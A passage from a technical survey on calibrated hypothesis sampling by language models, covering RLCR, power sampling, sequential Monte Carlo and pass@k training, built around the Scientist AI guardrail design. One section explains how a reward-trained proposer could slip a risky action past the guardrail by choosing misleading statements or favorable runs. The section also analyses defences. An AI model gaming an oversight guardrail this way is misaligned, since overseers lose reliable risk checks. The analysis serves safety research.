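Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks the model for an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Writing *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*(1 − *p*).

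On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for RLVR). On the six other datasets, it cut the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error.

None of this corrects how often the model proposes each answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward for an answer is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

so the best policy always gives the most probable answer. Damani and colleagues prove this as a desirable property, because it means that honesty costs nothing in accuracy. In the wet lawn example, "sprinkler" earns 0.5625 and "rain" earns 0.0625. A model that sampled from the posterior and reported honest confidences would average 0.4375, so training would push it toward always answering "sprinkler".

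The push is as strong as under ordinary RLVR. The two answers earn 0.75 and 0.25 there, so the gap in reward is 0.5 in both cases. In general, the gap under RLCR is the RLVR gap multiplied by the sum of the two answers' probabilities. With many competing theories, that sum is smaller, so the push is weaker, but it still favors the most probable theory.

The confidences could still serve as weights for the answers that do appear. Damani and colleagues drew several answers to each HotpotQA question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals clustered around 1, as they should when only one answer can be right. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals were often above 1.

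Later methods mostly improve how the model reports its confidence. Ma and colleagues proved that, for an overconfident model, improving accuracy and improving calibration can push the network's weights in opposing directions. They therefore reward the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens separately for honesty. Across five math benchmarks, this reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy. But the separation means that the honesty reward is never applied to the tokens that determine the model's answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains on confidence stated about the reasoning as well as the answer, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) looks for a better way to obtain confidence than having the model write it out.

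Puri and colleagues trained a model to list several distinct answers in one response, each with a confidence, and rewarded it for including correct answers and for giving accurate confidences. With three diagnoses per DDXPlus case, the ECE of the top diagnosis was 0.01. The three answers were always distinct, as the training explicitly required. This comes closer to what a Scientist AI needs, because the model states how probable each answer is and doesn't have to show it by how often it repeats the answer. However, the reward favors the three most probable answers, so the list leaves out a fourth theory even if that theory accounts for most of the risk.

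The method had a more worrying fault on HotpotQA, where the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1 even though its lists contained the correct answer less than 30% of the time. The ECE of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give a single answer. A hypothesis generator that does this leaves no probability for theories outside its list.

### Sampling from a known distribution

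Nobody knows the correct posterior for most scientific questions, so researchers test sampling calibration by asking models to sample from a specified distribution. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, using 1,000 independent calls per distribution and requesting one number per call. Ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution.

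Since all 11 models had been through post-training, that result doesn't show where the failure comes from. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on five targets, such as a fair coin and a choice among five options with specified probabilities. It measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1. A model that always answers A when asked for 70% A and 30% B scores 0.30.

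| Model | Base, average distance | Post-trained, average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Post-training made sampling worse in all three families, but the base models also sampled poorly. Their distances from the two uneven five-option targets were between 0.30 and 0.37.

Jang and colleagues also tested each stage of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published a version from every stage of training. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.442 after RLVR. RLVR added only 0.031 of the total increase of 0.206. For comparison, repeating the test with another random seed moved the Mistral base model's average from 0.20 to 0.16. RLVR came last, so it may have had less left to damage, but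 most of the loss occurred before it, and Mistral lost a great deal without any reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models show the same contrast. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit with their reasoning switched off and read the probabilities directly. OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3 and Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit, while neither base model put more than 14% on any digit. Gu and colleagues also asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of the servers only about once in 1,000 calls. A theory with a posterior of 0.25 would almost never appear if it were sampled at that rate.

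These models can often state a distribution correctly even when they fail to sample from it. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it returned A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write down the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.52 for sampling and 0.03 for describing. Giving the model a sampling algorithm to follow step by step hardly helped, because the algorithm starts from a random number and the model can't produce one. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

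Raising the temperature doesn't fix the calibration. On some targets, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by 14, whereas a 70-to-30 split requires a difference of 0.85. Reducing the difference that far would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

A program could take a description like GPT-4o's and draw the random samples itself if the description is accurate and the options are few enough to list, but neither condition is guaranteed. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, yet the probabilities it wrote out for individual outcomes were as wrong as its samples. Arabi and colleagues (using GRPO with a different reward) and Baldelli and colleagues both showed that further training on known distributions improves sampling, so neither language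 models nor reinforcement learning rules out accurate sampling.

These tests are easier than a scientist's problem in one respect, because the prompt supplies the probabilities, which a hypothesis sampler would have to work out from evidence. But the tests also require the model to be deliberately random. A model asked why the lawn is wet needs only to be uncertain about the cause, and its token probabilities may express that uncertainty even if it can't simulate rolling a die.

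### What the base model's frequencies measure

Base models do surprisingly well on that more natural task. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to group them by meaning. They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Among questions where that share is 70%, a calibrated model's most common answer should be right 70% of the time. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were close to calibrated on four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

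Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model gives its main answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording of that answer slightly less likely would improve the model's next-token predictions, so pretraining should already have made this correction. This requires the network to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with a given answer. With chain-of-thought reasoning it can't, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet, and in the experiments such reasoning made base models poorly calibrated too. A base model is therefore best calibrated when it answers without reasoning, which is less useful for generating hypotheses about a hard problem.

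Calibration across many questions also doesn't guarantee the right frequencies on any particular one. In the wet lawn example, rain had a prior probability of 0.75. A model that ignored the evidence and proposed rain 75% of the time would be calibrated over all mornings taken together. On a morning when the street is dry, it would propose rain three times as often as it should.

The more basic difficulty is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write. Suppose that 60% of the people who describe such mornings online blame rain, because most of them never looked at the street. A base model that imitated them perfectly would propose rain 60% of the time instead of the correct 25%, and training it on more text from the same people would not fix the error. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose must estimate how likely a claim is to be true, not how often people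 make it.

A collapsed model can even be closer to the posterior than a diverse one. Say reinforcement learning has taught the model to account for the dry street, and it now always answers "sprinkler". Its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.25, while the base model's is 0.35. The correct probability that the neighbor's lawn is wet is 0.30. The collapsed model predicts 0.10 and the base model predicts 0.58, so restoring the base model's diversity here would make the prediction worse.

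The folder example has the opposite problem. If people seldom write about programs that read a folder once a quarter, a base model might propose theory C 2% of the time instead of 20%. The estimated risk would then be about 2.5%, and the guardrail would allow the deletion even though the model had no reinforcement learning. The model might be even less likely to propose an explanation that nobody has written down, however well it fits the data.

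### Nine wordings against one

A correct posterior over theories doesn't determine how often a sampler should produce each string. Suppose two theories each have a posterior probability of 0.5, and the first can be phrased in nine ways but the second in only one. If training scores each string by the probability of the theory it expresses, all ten strings get the same score. A sampler that produces strings in exact proportion to their scores produces each one 10% of the time, so it proposes the first theory 90% of the time.

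In general, if theory θ has *n*<sub>θ</sub> phrasings that all receive the theory's score, then

$$P_{\text{sampled}}(\theta) = \sum_{y \text{ expresses } \theta} p(y) \;\propto\; n_\theta\, P(\theta \mid D)$$

The factor *n*<sub>θ</sub> grows quickly with the number of interchangeable words. A theory stated in a sentence with five words that each have three interchangeable versions has 243 phrasings. It would get 99.6% of the samples when compared with a theory that has the same posterior but only one phrasing.

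The remedy is to divide each theory's score among its phrasings, so that each of the nine gets a ninth. That requires knowing which phrasings express the same theory, and no one can list them all in advance. Grouping by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, works well when the answers are "Paris" and "It's Paris". It takes more judgment to decide whether "the sprinkler was on" and "the sprinkler's timer failed" are one theory or two.

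A base model avoids this trap as long as it samples at its original temperature. People choose what to claim as well as how to word it, so a model that imitates them already spreads each theory's share over its phrasings. But attempts to make its output more varied can bring the problem in. Suppose a base model gives both theories a total of 0.5, and each phrasing is a single token. The nine phrasings then have probabilities of about 0.056 each and the single phrasing has 0.5. Changing the temperature gives these results:

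| Temperature | Theory with nine phrasings | Theory with one phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Very high | 90% | 10% |

Entropy over strings rises at every step down the table, but the theories are in the right proportion only at a temperature of 1.

In the 2026 Scientist AI design, uneven phrasing mostly increases the computing needed, because the Predictor supplies the weights. If the Explainer proposed the second theory in 10% of draws instead of 50%, it would need 29 draws instead of five for a 95% chance of proposing it at least once. In the 2025 design, the same imbalance directly skews the answer.

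Restoring the base model's diversity doesn't by itself make the model sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability. It can bring back theories that reinforcement learning had suppressed, but they would appear in proportion to how often people write about them. Correcting this requires estimating each theory's prior and likelihood separately, and counting all phrasings of a theory as one.

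## Correcting a narrow sampler at run time

If another component can score each theory by its prior and likelihood, a system can keep a narrow sampler and correct its samples afterward. The correction needs many samples to account for a theory that the sampler rarely produces, and it cannot account for one that the sampler never produces.

### Importance weighting

The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which gives extra weight to theories that the sampler proposes too rarely. We write *q*(θ) for the probability that the sampler proposes theory θ.

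1. Draw *N* theories from *q*.
2. Give each draw the weight

$$w(\theta) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(D \mid \theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights sum to one, and use them to average the theories' predictions.

The numerator equals the posterior up to the constant factor *P*(*D*), which cancels in step 3, so the method avoids the impossible sum over every theory.

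In the folder example, dividing the posterior by the narrow sampler's frequencies gives these weights:

| Theory | Posterior | Narrow sampler's frequency | Weight per draw | Total weight in 1,000 typical draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused | 0.50 | 0.980 | 0.51 | 500 |
| B: annual report | 0.30 | 0.015 | 20 | 300 |
| C: billing program | 0.20 | 0.005 | 40 | 200 |

The totals are in the correct proportions, so the estimated risk is 13.1%. Smaller batches are much less reliable. If 100 draws contain 98 of A, one of B and one of C, the weighted estimate is 23%. If the last draw is a second B instead, the estimate is 1.4%. One draw can change the estimate this much because C has almost 80 times the weight of A.

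The *effective sample size* measures this unevenness:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals *N* if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single draw dominates. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard diagnostic for uneven weights. For the narrow sampler, it is about 7% of the number of draws in the long run, so 100 draws are worth roughly seven from a faithful sampler.

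The diagnostic can also be badly wrong, because it depends only on the theories that were sampled. About 13% of batches of 100 contain only theory A. All their weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, while the estimated risk is 1%. Altogether, 100 draws miss theory C about 61% of the time, and the guardrail then allows the deletion. Even with 1,000 draws, the guardrail allows it about 4% of the time. If the sampler gives C a probability of zero, no weighting can recover it. The estimate settles at 1.4%, and drawing more samples makes it look more certain without correcting it.

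With a reasoning model, *q*(θ) is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over every chain of reasoning that leads to the theory θ.

One could instead estimate *q*(θ) from how often the theory appears in the batch. A theory that appears *n* times in *N* draws has an estimated *q* of *n*/*N*, so its *n* draws have a combined weight of *N* times its prior times its likelihood, regardless of *n*. This is equivalent to listing the distinct theories and weighting each one once by its prior times its likelihood. Any batch that contains all three theories then gives exactly 13.1%, and the failure rate at 1,000 draws falls from 4% to 0.7%. The method works only if a program can recognize when two responses express the same theory and if the draws include nearly all of the plausible theories.

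The correction also needs a score for each hypothesis, but no formula gives the likelihood of a folder's access records under a hypothesis such as "a billing program reads the folder once a quarter". In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Predictor supplies these scores.

### Why a coherent Predictor gives the same answer for any statements

The Explainer in that design could choose statements just as narrowly, but its choices don't affect the answer of a Predictor that matches the posterior. The same is true of any *coherent* Predictor, one whose probabilities *Q* obey the rules of probability. With *z* again standing for a combination of truth values,

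$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(y, z \mid x) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

The first step splits the possibilities into cases that don't overlap and leave nothing out. The second applies the definition of conditional probability. Neither step depends on why the Explainer chose those statements, so a narrow choice adds no bias.

The identity doesn't require *Q* to be accurate, either. A coherent Predictor that wrongly puts the risk at 2% will still return 2% whichever set of statements is used, so a perfectly coherent Predictor gains nothing from an Explainer. The Explainer can improve an answer only if the Predictor's direct estimate disagrees with what its more specific estimates imply, and the specific estimates are better. A narrow Explainer reduces accuracy by missing such improvements.

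With ten statements, the sum has 1,024 terms, so Bengio and colleagues sample the truth values from the Predictor and average the resulting answers. The Predictor gives theory C a probability of 0.2, so if the Explainer's statements include C, the system treats it as true in about a fifth of its samples. Sampling adds random error, but this error is unbiased and shrinks with more samples.

### How statements can mislead an incoherent Predictor

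Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. The statements the Explainer raises can then change the answer. Suppose that a nightly backup probably covers the folder, but that restoring it would take too long to prevent a billing failure. The correct risk is therefore almost the same with or without the backup. An imperfect Predictor might nevertheless give these estimates:

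| Statement raised | Probability that it is true | Risk of harm if true | Risk of harm if false | Averaged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billing program reads the folder | 0.20 | 60% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| A nightly backup covers the folder | 0.90 | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |

The statement about the backup is relevant and probably true, and the Predictor gives it the correct probability. The mistake is in the risk estimates that follow from it. With the same log-odds threshold as before, the guardrail blocks the deletion in the first case and allows it in the second.

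A coherent Predictor would give the same average in both rows, so a system could pose several sets of statements to the Predictor and treat a large disagreement between their averages as a warning. But this test can't detect an explanation missing from every set, because the Predictor's unaided guesses may all lead to the same low figure.

Potash measured far smaller inconsistencies in today's best models than the one in this example, but did not search for statements that would push an estimate in a chosen direction.

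### A free generator and a neutral estimator

LawZero's researchers accept misleading proposals because they want the proposer to have creative freedom. A component that only returns probabilities can't invent hypotheses, ask good questions or assemble an explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues give those tasks to a generator, whose output takes effect only if a neutral estimator approves it. They also expect any hidden goals to be easier to discover, because explanations have to be explicit causal claims in ordinary language, which people can inspect.

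The prover–verifier systems that they take as a model guarantee that the verifier is very unlikely to accept a false claim, whatever a dishonest prover sends. Coherence would give the Predictor a similar guarantee, since no choice of statements could change its answer.

Without full coherence, the analogy is weaker. No further information can undo a valid proof, but an argument about risk can mislead by leaving out evidence for the other side, even if every statement in it is true. The Predictor might judge every statement about the backup correctly and still report too low a risk.

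A reward-trained proposer might learn to exploit this. Suppose developers use a reasoning model both to carry out tasks and to propose the statements that the guardrail considers, and reward it for completed tasks. The model gets no reward when an action is blocked, so training favors proposing statements that tend to lower the estimated risk. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model saying anything false.

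Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is that a plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion must violate the rules of probability somewhere, and their training objective penalizes the Predictor for such violations. But training reduces these violations without eliminating them, and a proposer can search for the ones that remain. If 1% of the possible sets of statements lead to a dangerously low estimate, trying 500 sets at random has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

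This matters for the paper's safety theorem, which relies on dangerous errors being rare because they require coordination. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that could cause harm only if its guardrail made 10,000 particular mistakes. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all of them would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. A proposer that searches for mistakes could produce coordinated errors that would almost never occur by chance. The theorem concerns how the Predictor is likely to turn out after training, and the paper leaves adversarial queries out of scope.

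A proposer can get around even a coherent Predictor by choosing among runs if the system samples truth values instead of summing over them. Suppose the Explainer raises theory C and the system draws 20 truth values. There is a 7% chance that theory C comes up true at most once and the guardrail allows the deletion, the same chance as with 20 draws from a faithful sampler. If the proposer could run the calculation ten times and submit the lowest result, it would get the deletion approved about half the time. Averaging all the runs, as the 2026 design does, prevents the proposer from picking a favorable one.

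For the same reason, developers could also keep the Explainer separate from any agent whose actions the guardrail screens. They could reward it only for making the Predictor more accurate, the rule Bengio and colleagues suggest for any learned component that selects tool calls. Fornasiere and colleagues cite work on debate, in which a second model argues the opposite case and has an incentive to mention the billing program. A model rewarded only for mathematics and programming seems more likely to omit an explanation by accident than to choose arguments strategically. Strategic selection is a more serious concern if the model's reward has ever depended on getting past a monitor.

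### Markov chain sampling from a base model

Instead of repairing the output of a reward-trained model, developers could return to its base model and try to recover the lost reasoning skill by sampling differently. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to do this without any training. They started from the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's probable responses more probable. If so, one can define a sharpened distribution directly and sample from it:

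$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

They call this the power distribution, and α = 4 worked best. Sampling at a low temperature sharpens the distribution over each token separately, while the power distribution sharpens the distribution over whole responses. For example, a model might produce three two-token responses, *ab* with probability 0.4 and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.3 each. Sampling at temperature 1/4 usually starts with *b*, the more probable first token, and produces *ab* only 16% of the time. The power distribution with α = 4 produces *ab*, the most probable complete response, 61% of the time.

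No one can compute the denominator, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their version works as follows:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from that position on.
3. The program compares the new text with the old, and either keeps the new text or returns to the old.
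4. After ten such attempts, the program adds another block and repeats the process.

Writing *y* for the old text, *y*′ for the new, and *g*(*y*′ | *y*) for the probability of rewriting *y* as *y*′, the program accepts the new text with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\,g(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\,g(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

The unknown denominator appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. If the model rewrites at its ordinary temperature, the ratio simplifies to (*p*(*y*′)/*p*(*y*))<sup>α−1</sup>. With α = 4, the sampler accepts a new text one time in eight if it is half as probable as the old one, and always if it is more probable. With enough steps, the texts follow the power distribution.

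On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO. Unlike GRPO, it did not lower pass@*k* at large *k*. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%.

Some of the reported gains from power sampling look too large. Karan and Du report that it raised the HumanEval accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 32.9% to 62.2%. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for the same model with ordinary sampling and 76.2% with power sampling, a gain of 12 points instead of 29.

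Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average response of 679 tokens. This multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the response, so with the same block length, a 32,000-token chain of reasoning would require more than 400 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The steps also have to run one after another, so extra processors do little to speed up a single response.

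### Sequential Monte Carlo

Azizi and colleagues target the same distribution with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which applies importance weighting gradually while the model writes. Their method, Power-SMC, runs 64 candidates in parallel:

1. Each candidate draws its next token at temperature 1/4.
2. The program multiplies the candidate's weight by the sum of *p*(*v*)⁴ over every possible next token *v*.
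3. Every 64 tokens, the program computes the effective sample size. If it is below 32, the program copies candidates with high weights, drops candidates with low weights, and makes all the weights equal again.
4. At the end, the program picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The factor in step 2 is about 0.89 when one token has a probability of 0.97 but only 0.016 when four tokens are equally likely, so candidates lose weight wherever the model is unsure of the next token. The exponent rises from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens to keep a few candidates from taking over early.

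Azizi and colleagues compared the methods on MATH500, giving accuracy and, for the sampling methods, time relative to ordinary sampling:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8%, 1.0× | 49.6%, 1.0× |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8%, 1.2× | 69.0%, 1.0× |
| Markov chain | 70.6%, 28.3× | 74.8%, 18.2× |
| Power-SMC | 71.5%, 1.6× | 76.1%, 1.5× |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 78.0% |

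More than half of the improvement comes from lowering the temperature, which takes almost no extra computing. Power-SMC adds seven to nine points. Its running time is short, but it uses a lot of computing because the processor generates 64 responses at once to return one.

The 64 candidates are also not independent, because after a resampling step they typically descend from only about 14 of the previous ones. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) identifies this loss of different reasoning paths as a weakness of the approach. A hypothesis sampler could lose unusual theories this way. Such a theory may require several improbable tokens before the text reaches the evidence in its favor, and by then the program may have dropped it.

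### Do the samplers reach their target?

Azizi and colleagues found nearly identical pass@*k* curves for Power-SMC and the Markov chain method. Both reached about 98% at *k* = 16, compared with about 90% for GRPO. They take the match as confirmation that the two methods sample from the same distribution, but matching curves don't confirm this because pass@*k* doesn't measure how a model spreads its probability over answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) makes the same point about pass@*k*.

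*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution. As α increases, the Markov chains get stuck and accept almost nothing except more probable text. The paper concludes that the samplers work as a search for high-probability responses and that α has little effect on them. If so, they can still be used to find one good answer, but their sampling frequencies would be seriously unreliable as weights.

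In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also describe the original algorithm as slow to explore. They attribute this to rewriting from random positions, which often wastes effort because most tokens in a response are nearly certain. Their version rewrites mostly from positions where the next token is uncertain.

The accuracy gains may not carry over to hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Karan and Du's sampler on three base models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, the sampler scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6, but still about 10 points lower than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME competition problems, it gave no consistent improvement. For one model, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition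 rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

The sampler didn't widen coverage either. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 MATH500 problems using the Markov chain and 408 using standard sampling. The Markov chain solved only two problems that standard sampling missed, and missed ten that standard sampling solved.

Zhang and colleagues had more success by combining the base model with its trained version. At each step, their program compares the two models' most probable tokens. If they differ, it takes the token from the trained model. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

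For an Explainer, this is more promising than sharpening because it keeps most of the reasoning skill and recovers some of the lost coverage. It requires access to the base model, and both models must run at every step. It also has no target distribution, so how often it samples a hypothesis has no clear meaning as a probability.

### Sharpening is not posterior sampling

Even a perfect power sampler would be the wrong tool for the 2025 Scientist AI design. Suppose a base model already proposed the three theories about the folder in exact proportion to their posterior. Raising those probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them gives:

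| Theory | Posterior | Sharpened with α = 4 | Risk of harm if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused | 0.50 | 0.866 | 0.01 |
| B: annual report | 0.30 | 0.112 | 0.02 |
| C: billing program | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.60 |

The estimated risk falls from 13.1% to 2.4%, and the guardrail allows the deletion. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so raising it to the fourth power counts both the prior and the evidence four times. Sharpening therefore introduces the same kind of overconfidence that makes reward-trained models poor samplers.

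Sharpening whole responses also favors answers with few derivations, just as a low temperature favors theories with few phrasings. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains that different derivations of the same answer compete with each other instead of adding to its support. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by six derivations, each with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer by one derivation with probability 0.4. Ordinary sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many samples would choose it. Sharpening with α = 4 gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that sharpening can lower the accuracy of majority voting.

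One can avoid this by summing each answer's probability over all its derivations before sharpening. Equally probable answers then stay equally probable, however many derivations each has. But sharpening still shifts probability from the other answers to the leading one, so theory C would still fall from 20% to 2%.

The same algorithms can also sample from distributions other than a sharpened one. Karan and Du point to earlier work that used both Metropolis–Hastings and sequential Monte Carlo to shift a language model's distribution toward an external reward. If the reward is the log-likelihood of the data and the base model proposes theories in proportion to their prior probability, the target distribution is the posterior.

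In the wet lawn example, such a base model would propose rain 75% of the time and the sprinkler 25% of the time. The acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, which are 0.10 for rain and 0.90 for the sprinkler. The program would always accept a move from rain to the sprinkler and accept a move back one time in nine. Over many steps it would spend a quarter of its time on rain and three quarters on the sprinkler, which match the posterior probabilities.

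For real questions, the program would need a likelihood for every theory it visited, and it could take a very long time to reach a theory that the base model rarely proposes. It would also have to start again for each new question, whereas amortized inference moves this work into training.

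## Fine-tuning a model to sample in proportion to probability

Fine-tuning can build the correction into the model's weights once, so that ordinary samples come out in the right proportions. Many training methods are meant to make reasoning more varied, but their target distributions are very different. A useful way to compare them is by the distribution each would produce if training worked perfectly.

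### Variety without a probability target

The oldest remedy for collapse is an entropy bonus, which adds α times the model's entropy to the expected reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, restate the standard result that the best policy is then

$$\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

This is the tilted distribution for a reference model that gives every string the same probability. In the three-answer example, A and B would each get about half the samples, regardless of how often the reference model produced them.

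That is a bad target for real responses because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish. If wrong strings outnumber correct ones by a factor of 10<sup>1,000</sup>, the correct ones hold most of the probability only when α is below about 0.0004. With a larger bonus, a perfectly trained model would produce mostly nonsense. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add in *FlowRL* that the bonus has little influence on learning when responses exceed 8,000 tokens.

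Pass@k training instead rewards a set of samples for its best member. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the goal of one such method as maximizing the expected best reward in the set, not the average. For a single prompt with a right-or-wrong check and a success rate *J*, the objective is 1 − (1 − *J*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This increases with *J*, so every split between A and B is still optimal.

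The gradient equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by *k*(1 − *J*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, so the model passes through the same states as before but slows down as it improves. With *k* = 8 and *J* = 0.90, the factor is less than one in a million. Training nearly stops while B still has its original probability of 0.10, and most of the learning comes from prompts that the model seldom solves.

The experiments fit this account. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better pass@4 and slightly lower average accuracy, and suggests the shift toward harder prompts as a possible reason. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy stayed fairly high with pass@k training but fell with ordinary training.

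Pass@k training has a more interesting optimum when the evidence leaves the answer uncertain. Write *p*(θ) for the posterior probability of each theory, and suppose the set earns a reward if any of its *k* samples names the true one. The objective becomes

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\left[1-(1-\pi(\theta))^k\right]$$

On the wet lawn mornings, the best policy for *k* = 2 proposes the sprinkler 75% of the time and rain 25%. This matches the posterior exactly, but only because there happen to be two theories and two samples. For *k* = 8, the split is 54% to 46%. In the folder example, theory C should get 20% of the samples, but the best policy gives it 3% for *k* = 2 and 29% for *k* = 8. Pass@k training can therefore give an Explainer good coverage, but how often it proposes each theory depends on *k* as well as on the evidence.

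Other methods directly reward the model for producing different responses. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a diversity bonus from the pretrained model's internal activations, and its trained models are competitive with both GRPO and the base model at every *k*. *SPS* (2026) reports more varied responses than those of either the base model or a GRPO model. *Poly-EPO* (2026) argues that methods which spread probability over correct responses give no credit to a promising attempt with a wrong final answer, so it rewards whole sets of responses instead. These methods may help a model search, but a bonus for being different depends on the chosen measure of difference, and an odd theory can earn it without being plausible.

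### Rehearsing what the model already knew

A model can also keep its answers varied by training on its old ones. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first has the starting model answer each training question eight times. Questions that it nearly always gets right go into a retention set, and the others go into an exploration set. Training then maximizes reward on the exploration set, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. On the retention set, it minimizes the forward KL from the starting model, which amounts to supervised training on that model's own correct responses.

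They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries for a benchmark called Bird, then tested it on Bird, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics:

| Model | Bird, single answer (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) | Mathematics, average pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
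| Forward KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two penalties preserved about the same coverage, and both ended with less coverage than the starting model. Rehearsal was clearly better on tasks unlike the training data.

For a hypothesis sampler, the method's weakness is that it rehearses only what the model is sure of, which leaves the model's uncertainty exposed to reward maximization. Li, Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that the model answers correctly eight times out of eight. A model that proposes the sprinkler three times in four would name it in all eight attempts only 10% of the time. The other 90% of these cases would go into the exploration set, where nothing protects the probability the model gives to rain.

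### The trajectory-balance loss

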